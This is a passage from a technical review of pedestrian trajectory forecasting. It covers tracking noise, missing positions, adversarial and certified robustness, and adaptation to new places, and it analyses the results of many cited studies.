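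Pedestrian data contain both stable and unstable non-causal features. The track of a stranger waiting at the same red light is a useful cue in any city if the forecaster has no data on the light, whereas a tracker's noise reading is unreliable. A rule that discards every non-causal feature would remove both, so stability is a better criterion than causation for choosing a forecaster's inputs.

Interventions are the right target for the robot's own movements, because the robot chooses them. In recorded traffic, braking and crossing are correlated partly because drivers often brake when they expect a pedestrian to cross. To predict what a pedestrian will do if the robot brakes, a planner needs the effect of braking itself, separate from the drivers' anticipation. The four methods do not address this, because three of them intervene on the pedestrian's past and CaDeT intervenes on hidden features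 of the scene.

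## Errors in the observed positions

A forecaster that has learned no spurious correlations from its training scenes can still fail if the positions it receives are wrong. The noise-level test used clean coordinates, so it did not cover this problem. In practice, the positions come from detection and tracking software, which makes several kinds of error.

### What detectors and trackers get wrong

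Jitter is a small error in each position that changes from frame to frame, for example because the box drawn around a pedestrian widens when she swings her arms. Gaps appear when a pillar or another person hides a pedestrian, and a pedestrian who has just come into view has a short history. An identity switch joins the start of one person's track to the end of another's, which can look like a sudden sprint or a sharp turn.

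A camera on a moving robot adds further errors. If the robot misjudges its heading by one degree, everyone 10 metres away appears to shift sideways by 17 centimetres in the same direction. Crowds hide people from the camera, which tends to cause gaps and identity switches together, so the input is often worst where people interact most.

The hand-annotated ETH-UCY tracks contain little tracking error. Uhlemann and colleagues value Argoverse 2 for its realistic tracking errors, but *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) calls the dataset highly curated, because its creators refined the tracks offline and included road users up to 250 metres away. Its tracks can be noisier than hand annotations but still much cleaner than those a car has while driving.

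### How 5 centimetres become 88

The constant velocity model magnifies an error in the latest position, and an error in the position before it can make matters worse. If the two errors are $e^t$ and $e^{t-1}$, the forecast $k$ steps ahead is off by

$$(k+1)\,e^t - k\,e^{t-1}.$$

If the errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the forecast error at step $k$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{(k+1)^2 + k^2}$, which is $17.7\sigma$ at the twelfth step. When $\sigma$ is 5 centimetres, that is 88 centimetres per coordinate.

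Using older positions reduces this error sharply. If the model uses the average velocity over all seven observed intervals, $(p^8 - p^1)/7$, the error at the twelfth predicted step is $\tfrac{19}{7}e^8 - \tfrac{12}{7}e^1$, with a standard deviation of $3.2\sigma$, or 16 centimetres. Fitting a straight line to all eight positions lowers the standard deviation to $2.4\sigma$, or 12 centimetres. The finding that networks lose no accuracy when they see only the last step came from clean recordings and may not hold when the tracker is noisy.

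Averaging adds error when people change speed. Suppose a woman walks at 0.5 metres per step for five intervals, then slows to 0.25 metres per step for the last two and stays at that speed. Her average velocity over the seven intervals is 0.43 metres per step, so the averaging model overshoots by 2.1 metres at the twelfth predicted step. On clean data, the ordinary constant velocity model would have predicted her position exactly.

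The benefit of a longer history also depends on how errors are correlated over time. Trackers smooth their output, so an error in one frame tends to persist into the next. If errors in neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.85, and this is multiplied by 0.85 for each further step between frames, the factor by which the last-step model amplifies position errors drops from 17.7 to 6.9, while the averaging model's factor drops only from 3.2 to 2.7. If all eight positions are shifted by the same 5 centimetres, both forecasts are off by 5 centimetres, and the shift cannot be detected from the history, however long it is.

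### Gaps filled with positions from somewhere else

Chib and Singh (2024), in *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with Missing Data*, deleted positions at random from the eight observed steps of ETH-UCY tracks. Their easy version removed up to four positions and their hard version four to seven. They tried six general methods for filling gaps in time series, and an attention network called SAITS usually did best. They then gave the completed histories to six forecasters. The table shows the ADE in metres for four of them, on HOTEL and averaged over the other four scenes.

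| Forecaster | HOTEL, complete | HOTEL, easy | HOTEL, hard | Others, complete | Others, easy | Others, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBEBM-ET | 0.12 | 0.13 | 3.31 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| GPGraph | 0.18 | 0.19 | 1.89 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| TUTR | 0.11 | 1.31 | 3.36 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| EqMotion | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Outside HOTEL, a few filled gaps increase the error of most of these forecasters only slightly, while losing at least half the history roughly doubles the error for all but EqMotion. Chib and Singh conclude that existing forecasters cannot handle imputed data.

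The HOTEL results reflect how badly the missing positions were filled in more than how well the forecasters work. SAITS filled in positions on that scene with an average error of 2.2 metres per coordinate in the easy version and 2.6 metres in the hard one. People in HOTEL move only about 0.18 metres per step, or 1.3 metres over the observed history, so copying any known position from the same track would usually have been more accurate. SAITS probably learned the coordinates of its training scenes and placed people there, which is the same mistake forecasters make with absolute positions. Drawing a straight line between the nearest known positions needs no training and cannot make this mistake, but it was not among the six methods.

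The easy HOTEL results are also hard to reconcile with one another. About a quarter of the positions were missing, often including the latest, yet LBEBM-ET's error rose by only a centimetre when those were replaced with positions metres away. One of the two sets of figures may not describe the data the forecasters received.

Deleting observed positions at random is an imperfect model of real gaps, because a person who walks behind an obstacle usually disappears for several frames in a row.

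### Histories from a robot's camera

In *EgoTraj-Bench*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) obtained errors from a real camera by using recordings in which a mobile robot and overhead cameras filmed the same people indoors. They ran a standard detector and tracker on the robot's video and projected the results onto the floor plan. They then paired each noisy history with the same person's clean past and future from the overhead view. In the resulting 36,947 pairs, 37 percent of the observed positions were missing or implausible.

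They also used T2FPV-ETH, an older simulated dataset that gives every ETH-UCY pedestrian a virtual camera. The table shows the best-of-20 ADE in metres. The CoFE module fills in missing positions and leaves the others unchanged.

| Forecaster | Simulated view | Simulated view, with CoFE | Real robot | Real robot, with CoFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRNN | 1.51 | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| SGNet | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
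| TUTR | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MoFlow | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| BiFlow | 0.60 | – | 0.19 | – |

MoFlow's error rose from about 0.20 with clean histories to 0.67 with noisy ones, but this was in simulation, where the noisy histories were on average between 1.2 and 5.7 metres from the true ones, depending on the scene. The average for the real robot was 0.66 metres. Liu and colleagues report no result with clean histories for the robot recordings, so the loss of accuracy caused by its camera is unknown. The real test is also milder because they kept only people with at least three valid positions and marked as invalid any position that implied a speed above 2 metres per second, which removes the largest jumps caused by identity switches.

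Filling gaps helped the weaker forecasters and slightly harmed the best one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a patched history, in which corrected positions alternate with uncorrected ones, contains artificial jumps. During training, their own forecaster, BiFlow, also learns to reconstruct the entire clean history, using the same encoder for both tasks. On the robot data, its error was only 0.02 metres lower than MoFlow's with 20 guesses, but 0.14 metres lower (0.70 against 0.84) with a single guess. Twenty guesses can partly compensate for uncertainty about a person's current position, so best-of-20 scores can understate the effect of noisy input.

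### When the number of observed steps changes

A pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus may have been in view for less than a second. A network trained on eight observed positions can often take just two as input, but Monti and colleagues found that its error rises abruptly even if only the first of the eight is missing. The error was always lowest when training and testing used the same number of observed positions.

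Part of the reason is how transformers (networks that compare all steps of a sequence with one another) keep track of time. *Adapting to Length Shift* (Xu and Fu, 2024) examined AgentFormer, which labels each position with a number that includes the length of the history. With two observed positions instead of eight, the label for the same moment falls by six, so the network receives labels that never stood for those moments in training. The network also rescales its internal features with values learned from eight-step histories, but features from shorter histories have a different average and spread.

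Simply mixing lengths in training did not work well. The table gives the results of Monti and colleagues on ETH-UCY, as ADE for a single prediction.

| Training | Two positions | Eight positions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each length | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| One network for all lengths | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Second network generates the missing past | 0.50 | – |
| Distillation | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Distillation starts with a teacher network that sees all eight positions. A student network then receives only the last two and learns to match both the true future and the teacher's internal features. The student learns which futures usually follow a given pair of positions, but it cannot recover a turn that it never saw. The paper's examples include pronounced turns on which it fails.

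FlexiLength, the method of Xu and Fu, needs only one round of training. It runs short, medium and long versions of each history through shared weights but gives each length its own time labels and rescaling values, and trains the two shorter versions to match the forecast from the longest. On the driving dataset Argoverse 1, a forecaster trained on 30 steps had a best-of-six ADE of 1.23 metres when it received only 10. Training separately for 10 steps gave 0.92, and FlexiLength gave 0.81. FlexiLength also reduced the error with all 30 steps from 0.69 to 0.65, so it adds training time without reducing accuracy on full histories. Two other recent papers present related methods. *Adaptive Output Steps* (2025) transfers knowledge between tracks of different lengths, and *SHARP* (2026) builds its forecasts from short windows that it updates as new observations arrive.

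A shorter history can even be an advantage if the tracker is poor. Monti and colleagues replaced the annotated histories in the Stanford Drone Dataset with the output of the tracker Deep SORT. The ADE of the network with eight positions rose from 0.55 to 0.84 metres, while that of the distilled network with two positions rose from 0.60 to 0.77 metres. With the annotated histories, the distilled network's error was 9 percent higher than that of the network with eight positions.

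This result differs from the worked example, where a longer history made the forecast steadier, but the example assumed equally accurate positions and a method that averages them. Deep SORT's errors were larger over longer stretches of track, and the eight-step network had been trained on clean tracks, so its training did little to favour averaging. In one scene, though, tracking raised the error less with eight positions (from 0.37 to 0.39 metres) than with two (from 0.38 to 0.46 metres). The test was lenient because the researchers left out everyone whose identity the tracker had switched.

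### Filters and noisy training on real tracker output

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies under the same conditions. It tested them on the uncorrected output of a tracker for two sets of surveillance videos, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT. For ETH-UCY it used a detector-based substitute, because the recordings have no annotated boxes. The table gives the best-of-20 ADE in metres, averaged over the three forecasters tested.

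| Training and input | Oxford Town Centre | VIRAT | ETH-UCY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, raw tracker input | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Clean training, Kalman-filtered input | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Training on the tracker's output | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Training with artificial noise | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Artificial noise and distillation | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of a person's position and velocity and combines it with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is assumed to be more reliable. It needs no retraining, and here it removed between a seventh and a third of the error.

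Training on the tracker's own output did no better on average than the filter, although it matches the test conditions most closely. A likely reason is that the network can memorise the tracker's errors on the training video, because they never change, while artificial noise differs every time the network sees a track.

The kind of artificial noise matters too. Da Silva Martins and colleagues wanted errors that drift as a tracker's do, so they generated each error from the last one:

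$$n_{t+1} = n_t - \theta\,n_t\,\Delta t + \sigma_i\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t .$$

The middle term pulls the error back towards zero at rate $\theta$, and $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise, scaled by a value $\sigma_i$ drawn for each person from the errors of a real tracker. For the forecaster VISTA on Oxford Town Centre, independent noise reduced the ADE from 1.56 to 0.92 metres, and drifting noise reduced it to 0.64. For another forecaster, MART, independent noise reduced the error from 0.79 to 0.60, and drifting noise reduced it only slightly further, to 0.58.

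In the last row of the table, a teacher model trained on clean tracks forecasts from the clean history, and a student model learns to approximate that forecast from a corrupted version of the same history.

All of these forecasters were trained on the first 80 percent of each surveillance video and tested on the rest. A network that has learned where people usually walk on a street can use that knowledge to compensate for errors in the observed positions, which in this test would look like robustness to tracking errors. Running the same comparison on a street that was not in the training data would show how much of the gain remains.

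In *NATRA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) try to learn features that carry as little information about the noise as possible. They argue that the method can in principle handle any kind of noise, because no part of it is designed for a particular kind. However, it cannot handle a constant shift of the whole track, because such a shift can't be detected from the positions. The code is not public, so Da Silva Martins and colleagues wrote their own version. It had an average ADE of 0.65 metres on Oxford Town Centre, slightly worse than plain training with artificial noise. This is weak evidence against the original, because the result comes from a reconstruction by researchers with a rival method.

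Neither these comparisons nor those of Liu and colleagues show how much accuracy the noise-trained forecasters lose on clean histories. Some loss is likely, because a network that has learned to treat small deviations as jitter will react late when a deviation is the start of a real turn, just as the averaging model reacted late when the woman slowed down.

### Passing the tracker's uncertainty to the forecaster

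A forecaster could avoid that loss if it knew which positions to trust. Da Silva Martins and colleagues therefore replace each observed point with a bell-shaped distribution that covers two sources of doubt: how precisely the detector located a person, and which detection belongs to the track. If candidate detection $k$ has position $\mu_k$, covariance $\Sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$, the combined covariance is

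$$\Sigma = \sum_k w_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad \mu = \sum_k w_k \mu_k .$$

Suppose that two detections 1 metre apart are equally likely to be the man the tracker is following, and each has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Along the line between them, the variance of his position is 0.29 square metres, of which 0.04 comes from detection noise and 0.25 from not knowing which detection is him. This gives a standard deviation of 0.54 metres. The position passed to the forecaster is the midpoint between the two detections, where perhaps nobody is standing, and the large standard deviation is the only sign that it is unreliable.

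For VISTA trained with artificial noise, adding this information to the input reduced the ADE on Oxford Town Centre from 0.72 to 0.67 metres. Letting the network also output distributions reduced it to 0.64 metres. These gains are modest compared with the effect of training with noise.

The detector's part of the covariance is a rough substitute that takes the width and height of the box as standard deviations and enlarges them when the detector's confidence is low. The researchers warn that it isn't calibrated. Box size also depends on where in the picture a person is walking, so an uncertainty input can become a false cue in the same way as the artificial noise reading. Rescaling the reported uncertainties at test time while leaving the positions alone would check for this.

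The method does not handle missing positions or repair a history after an identity switch, so these two errors, which are among the most damaging, need other remedies.

### Noise from sensors and from other vehicles' reports

Cars may soon also receive positions from other vehicles by radio, through vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. These positions include the sender's error in locating itself, which can be much larger than a sensor's error. Salehi and colleagues added both kinds of noise to Argoverse 2, whose scenes mix pedestrians with vehicles. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 percent of the distance, or 5 centimetres at 50 metres. The noise in reported positions, which are used for road users that the car's sensors cannot see, has a standard deviation of up to 2 metres in the main test. The table shows errors for DeMo++, a leading forecaster trained on the clean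 data.

| Noise | Best-of-six ADE (m) | Best-of-six FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Sensor noise only | 0.86 | 1.39 |
| Sensor noise, reports off by 0.5 m | 1.33 | 1.88 |
| Sensor noise, reports off by 2 m | 2.46 | 3.40 |

Salehi and colleagues found that errors of at most about 14 centimetres raised the ADE of DeMo++ by 41 percent, although they describe the forecasters as relatively robust to sensor noise. Argoverse 2 has ten positions per second, so independent errors of 5 centimetres in two consecutive positions change the apparent speed by 0.7 metres per second, half the speed of a pedestrian.

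Heavy noise also makes the forecaster's ranking of its predicted paths less reliable. *Mind the Noise* (2026), an earlier study of DeMo++, reports that under such noise the path the model rates most likely is often the least accurate of the six. A planner that follows the top-rated path would face larger errors than the best-of-six scores suggest.

The researchers then compared a Kalman filter with retraining on noisy data, in which reported positions had errors of 0.1 to 2 metres. With errors of 5 metres, far beyond the training range, DeMo++ had an FDE of about 3.0 metres with the filter and 1.5 after retraining. Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive of the five forecasters tested, had an FDE of 9.8 metres with the filter and 1.8 after retraining.

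Retraining clearly worked better than filtering, but the comparison was unfair to the filter. Its settings assumed position errors of about 30 centimetres at every noise level, so it gave far too much weight to observed positions that were off by metres. A filter given the actual noise level would have smoothed much more.

The noise may also favour retraining. If the error at each time step is independent, as the description suggests, a network can reduce it by averaging over 50 observed positions. But a vehicle that has misjudged its own location is likely to be wrong by a similar amount for several seconds, and averaging doesn't remove that error. Salehi and colleagues don't state how accurate the retrained forecasters are on the original clean data. With noise inside the training range, the retrained forecasters' errors were at most about 1.2 times the original forecasters' error on clean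 data. This suggests a limit on any accuracy lost on clean data, but doesn't measure the loss.

A network can learn a model of the errors when a filter has no suitable one. *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents* (2025) does this for people outside the camera's view, and trains its denoising network without clean tracks because no sensor can supply them.

### Random and worst-case errors

All the tests so far use errors that arise by chance or imitate chance. An adversarial test searches for the small change to a history that increases the forecast error most. The usual method calculates which change would increase that error fastest, takes a small step in that direction, scales the total change back if it exceeds a limit, and repeats. The altered histories used to test CaDeT are one example.

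The constant velocity model again shows the difference between a random change and the worst one. Both are limited to a total size of 0.1 metres, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all 16 observed coordinates. A random change shifts each coordinate by about 2.5 centimetres and typically moves the twelfth predicted position by 0.6 metres. The worst change shifts only the last two observed positions, in opposite directions, and moves the same predicted position by 1.8 metres.

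A forecaster that does well on average under random noise can still fail badly under a rare combination of errors. However, the worst-case errors may be ones that no tracker would ever produce. Worst-case tests are therefore more relevant when somebody might tamper with the input, and random noise is the better test when the sensor is merely poor.

Defences tuned to known attacks have often failed against stronger ones, so researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees that hold for every change to the input up to a given size.

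### What a certified forecast guarantees

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, obtain such a guarantee by a method called randomised smoothing. They make 100 copies of a history, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, pass the copies through a smoothing filter and then the forecaster, and take the median of each predicted coordinate. If the original history changes by a total of at most $R$, each coordinate of the median must stay between two quantiles of the noisy forecasts:

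$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)} \;\le\; \tilde f(X + r) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)} \qquad \text{for all } \lVert r\rVert \le R .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $R = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ metres, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles. The result holds for any change of that size because a small shift of the history only slightly alters the mix of noisy copies.

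The guarantee limits how far the forecast can move, but the forecast may still be wrong. The table shows results on a benchmark that combines ETH-UCY with another pedestrian dataset. The certified FDE is the distance from the true endpoint to the furthest point that the guarantee allows. The last two columns give the share of forecasts that collide with a neighbour's true path, and the share with at least one neighbour inside the guaranteed region.

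| Forecaster | FDE, original (m) | FDE, smoothed (m) | Certified FDE (m) | Collisions, smoothed | Neighbour inside region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBots | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

At the lowest noise setting, smoothing raises FDE on clean data by only 1 to 6 percent. The guaranteed regions are wide, however, and in about half of all cases a person's region is already occupied by someone else, so a planner could not keep it clear of other people. More smoothing noise shrinks the regions but makes the forecasts less accurate. For EqMotion at an FDE of 1.2 metres, the filter reduced the distance from the forecast to the edge of the final region from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

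The limit of 0.1 metres applies to all nine observed positions together, so if each moves by the same distance, none can move more than 3.3 centimetres. Independent jitter of 5 centimetres per coordinate has a typical total size of 21 centimetres, about twice the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover the jitter in the worked example or the larger errors from an identity switch. The main results also assume errors only in the target's own history. When neighbours' positions could be wrong too, the distance to the edge of EqMotion's region grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

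For forecasters with 20 guesses, Bahari and colleagues certify the guess closest to the true path, which a car cannot identify in advance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, address this by certifying the whole set of guesses, up to a small error rate. They also ask a different question, namely how large a change can be before the smoothed forecaster's error passes a safety threshold. If at least a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts is safe, with $p$ above one half, the certified radius is

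$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

At an ADE threshold of 2 metres, *Trajectron++* had a certified radius of 0.73 metres for one pedestrian in HOTEL, the largest possible with the chosen noise and number of samples. AgentFormer and MemoNet got no certificate at that threshold because some of their predictions were too far from the true path. This test partly penalises varied predictions, so Zhang and colleagues also certify the best prediction alone.

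Smoothing with larger noise can reduce accuracy on clean data. MemoNet's best-of-20 ADE on ETH-UCY rose from 0.21 to 0.39 metres at $\sigma = 0.4$ and to 0.59 at $\sigma = 1$. Trajectron++ improved slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26 at $\sigma = 1$, but the smoothed version selects its 20 paths from 200,000 noisy forecasts, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

A threshold of 2 metres is generous for slow walkers. If someone keeps walking straight at HOTEL's average pace of 0.18 metres per step, a forecaster that predicts everybody will stand still has an ADE of 1.17 metres for that person. It could therefore receive a certificate, with more than 0.8 metres to spare for errors in the observed position.

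## Motion style and adaptation to a new place

Motion style, such as the side on which people pass each other, would differ between places even with a perfect tracker. Unlike observation noise, these habits affect where people step next, so a forecaster should learn the style of each new place rather than suppress it.

### How an invariance penalty can discard a real habit

The invariance penalty is higher when a network's best output layer would differ between training scenes, whatever the reason. Suppose two people walk straight at each other. In scene A each steps 0.4 metres aside, and in scene B, where people keep more distance, each steps 0.8 metres aside. Ordinary training (ERM) on equal numbers of examples from each scene produces a prediction of 0.6 metres, which is wrong by 0.2 metres in both.

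The cue in this example is a person approaching head-on. Its best weight is twice as large in B as in A, so a strong penalty pushes the network to drop the cue. The network then predicts that nobody steps aside, and its error rises to 0.4 metres in A and 0.8 metres in B. When the unreliable cue is a noise reading, the network can use the observed start of a turn instead, but it has no such substitute before a sidestep begins.

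A network could predict both sidesteps correctly only if it had a separate input describing the local habit in each scene.

### Simulated crowds that keep different distances

Liu and colleagues, who devised the noise-cue test, built a forecaster with such an input. The styles in real recordings are largely unknown, so the team simulated people crossing a circle, using the same collision-avoidance model as Rahimi and colleagues (ORCA). In the three training crowds, people kept at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres apart. The test crowds included new minimum distances, both between the training values (0.4 metres) and above them (0.6 to 0.8 metres).

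The forecaster has two encoders. The first, $\phi$, reads a person's observed past $x$ and is meant to capture what holds everywhere. The second, $\psi$, reads $o$, one or more longer recordings from the same place in which the style is fully visible, and summarises them as a style vector $c$. A small network $f$, the style modulator, uses $c$ to adjust the features before the decoder $g$ predicts the path:

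$$z = \phi(x), \qquad c = \psi(o), \qquad \hat{y} = g\big(z + f(z, c)\big).$$

Training starts with $\phi$ and $g$, under the invariance penalty. The style encoder then learns to give similar vectors to two recordings from the same crowd and dissimilar vectors to recordings from different crowds. This task doesn't fix the number of styles in advance, so a new style can be added without rebuilding the network. Finally, $\phi$ is frozen while the other parts are trained jointly to forecast.

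The table shows the ADE, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Training distances | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.192 | 0.309 |
| Invariance penalty alone | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| Style encoder alone | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.242 |
| Both | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.221 |

At 0.6 metres, the combined model's error is 44 percent lower than ERM's, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the style encoder. The penalty alone does not reduce the error. Adding it to the style encoder seems to help more as the distance grows, but even at 0.8 metres the difference of 0.021 is about as large as the spread between training runs. ERM performs as well at 0.4 metres as at its training distances, so its performance worsens only outside the training range.

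The comparison favours the style encoder because it receives recordings of the test crowd, while the ERM model receives only eight observed steps, during which two people may not yet have come near each other. The error of 0.107 therefore comes from a forecaster that already has information about the new crowd. Researchers would have to give the same recordings to an ordinary network to find out whether the separate encoder matters or only the extra information.

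Liu and colleagues say the penalty failed because it tends to discard style. The table doesn't confirm this, because a network that had lost a useful cue should have done worse than ERM, but this one did equally well. Perhaps the observed steps contained so little evidence of style that there was nothing to discard.

### Updating one small module

If a new crowd differs only in the distance people keep, most of what the network has learned about walking still holds. Liu and colleagues tested this by training their model further on examples from the 0.6-metre crowd, in batches of 64. With a single batch, updating all the style-related parts made the forecasts worse on average. Updating only the modulator $f$ worked much better. After two batches (128 examples), the model updated this way was as accurate as a fully updated model after five (320 examples).

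The reason is statistical. In ordinary linear regression, estimating $p$ coefficients from $n$ examples adds about

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n}$$

to the expected squared error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of whatever the inputs can't predict. With 64 examples, estimating two coefficients adds 3 percent of $\sigma^2$, and estimating 32 adds 50 percent. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but they too can fit the quirks of 64 particular people if every weight is free to change.

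The benefit of the small module depends on whether it can express how the new place differs. A modulator that has only adjusted for personal distance may help little where people also walk faster. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their style vector combines all such habits, without separating passing side from personal distance.

They also tried the approach on the Stanford Drone Dataset with the forecaster Y-Net, and the small update again needed fewer examples. Because they divided that dataset by type of road user and average speed, the result supports small updates in general but does not show that the module can learn the customs of a place.

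### What a robot can see of a new place

Adaptation methods differ in what data they may use from the new place. Some use none. Others, like T-GNN, use unlabelled tracks, which contain the observed part of each path but not its future. A third group uses a few complete tracks.

Adaptation without labels makes sense for photographs, which stay unlabelled until a person describes them. In forecasting, the label is the path the pedestrian went on to take, which a robot can record by watching for another 4.8 seconds. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that adaptation without labels suits forecasting poorly, because future paths can be collected without human effort and the priority is to need few of them.

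In the HOTEL recording, about 32 people a minute passed the camera. At that rate, a robot would see 128 people in four minutes, although they would be less varied than 128 people seen on different days. A robot that stays in one place starts with no paths but soon collects complete ones. A car driving through loses sight of many people before the full eight seconds are over, but a broken track usually still contains part of the person's future path, and a network can train on that part.

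### Corrections to a straight path, with no data from the new place

Huang and colleagues built a forecaster that learns corrections to the constant velocity path and needs no data from the new place. In training, it starts from the best of five straight paths, spread up to 60 degrees on either side of the person's heading. They tested it on the 20 scene-to-scene tasks of Xu and colleagues.

Starting from the constant velocity path lowered the average best-of-20 ADE of *Social-STGCNN* from 0.89 to 0.49 metres, and choosing among several straight paths during training lowered it to 0.44. The largest gains came on moves between scenes where differences in walking speed had caused large errors. On the move from HOTEL to ZARA1, where people walk about twice as fast, the error fell from 2.06 to 0.41 metres.

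Most of this improvement comes from the rule that people keep the same speed and direction, with little from the learned corrections. Huang and colleagues also trained the original *Social-STGCNN* only on artificial tracks, all straight lines at constant speeds of 0 to 5 metres per second, and it reached an average ADE of 0.47.

The corrections can also make a forecast worse. For an artificial walker who goes straight on at 1 metre per second, the constant velocity path is exactly right, but the corrected forecast of a network trained on UNIV was off by 0.24 metres. The error was much larger, 1.12 metres, when the same network did not start from the constant velocity path.

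The comparison leaves out the constant velocity model. Schöller and colleagues measured a best-of-20 ADE of 0.28 for their version with random headings, on somewhat easier tracks. Uhlemann and colleagues found a difference of a third for the single-path version. Raising 0.28 by a third gives about 0.37, which is still below 0.44.

A network trained in several places can learn more than one motion style. AdapTraj, the method of Qian and colleagues, separates features common to all its training places from features specific to each, and combines the specific ones to forecast motion in an unfamiliar place. This should work best when the new place's style lies between known styles, as the 0.4-metre crowd's did.

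### Self-training on the network's own guesses

*Uncertainty-aware pseudo labels for domain adaptation in pedestrian trajectory prediction* (Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues, 2023) adapts the forecaster SGNet to a new scene using unlabelled paths recorded there. SGNet is first trained on one scene. It then predicts the missing futures in the new scene, and these predictions serve as training targets.

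Some guesses are bad, so the method estimates how far to trust each one. It runs the network 20 times on the same track, switching off a random 60 percent of the units in some of its layers each time, and measures the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the 20 predicted paths. One of the 20, picked at random, becomes the target $\tilde{y}_i$. The loss on the new scene is

$$L_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\,\lVert \hat{y}_i - \tilde{y}_i \rVert^2},$$

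so a guess on which the 20 runs agree counts for more. Two copies of the network take part. A "student" learns from these targets and from the labelled source scene, while a "teacher", whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, makes the next round of guesses and the final forecasts.

On the same 20 tasks, the average best-of-20 ADE fell from 0.69 to 0.39 metres. But the method also includes rotating the source tracks by up to 60 degrees, which requires nothing from the new place. Poibrenski and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

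| Version | Average ADE | Average FDE |
|---|---|---|
| SGNet | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| With random switching-off when forecasting | 0.65 | 1.24 |
| With self-training | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| With rotated source tracks | 0.39 | 0.71 |

Rotation accounts for 0.21 of the 0.30 metres, and self-training for 0.05. Self-training could contribute more once the source tracks are rotated, because better forecasts make better training targets, but no reported run uses rotation without self-training.

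The weighting also has a weakness, because the 20 runs can agree on a wrong prediction. If the network has learned the slow pace of HOTEL, all 20 runs may predict that a fast walker in ETH will slow down, and the method will give that mistake a high weight in training. The researchers' plots include many predictions with low variance and high error.

### Adversarial adaptation

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Prediction Method for person under WSN*, proposed another way to use unlabelled paths. As in T-GNN, the aim is to make the features of the two scenes alike, but here a second network learns to detect the differences. This discriminator receives a summary of the features and tries to tell which scene they came from. The encoder learns to forecast well and to make the discriminator fail:

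$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\; L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda L_d, \qquad \min_{\text{discriminator}}\; L_d ,$$

where $L_d$ is the discriminator's classification loss. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks makes this possible in a single pass. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the training signal on the way back.

Adding the adaptation module lowered the average ADE over the 20 tasks from 0.62 to 0.47 metres. The full method reached 0.42 by combining forecasts from two networks, one that keeps many links between people and one that keeps few. That figure is the best result from the grids of threshold settings the researchers compared, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

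Jiang and colleagues' module still contains two fixed statistical measures of the difference between scenes, the kind of measure they want to replace. In their tuning runs, the discriminator alone gave an ADE of 0.53 at best. Adding a fixed measure for features of nearby people lowered this to 0.45, and adding another for predicted speeds lowered it to 0.43, so the fixed measures evidently still account for much of the module's accuracy.

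Any method that makes two places indistinguishable can also erase differences in motion style. If the observed steps show that people in one scene keep more distance, the discriminator can use that difference to identify the scene, and the encoder then learns to remove it. The measure for predicted speeds avoids this problem for walking speed only, because it rescales the predictions by the ratio of the speeds observed in the two scenes before comparing them.

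### How much complete paths add

Poibrenski and colleagues also trained SGNet on the source scene and complete real paths from the target scene's validation set. They call this version an oracle because their own method is not allowed to use the future part of those paths. A robot that has spent a while in one place would have this kind of data.

| Method | Data from the new place | ADE without method | ADE with method |
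|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-path corrections (Huang and colleagues) | None | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Self-training and rotation (Poibrenski and colleagues) | Unlabelled paths | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Adaptation module (Jiang and colleagues) | Unlabelled paths | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Training on real paths (Poibrenski and colleagues) | Complete paths | 0.69 | 0.25 |

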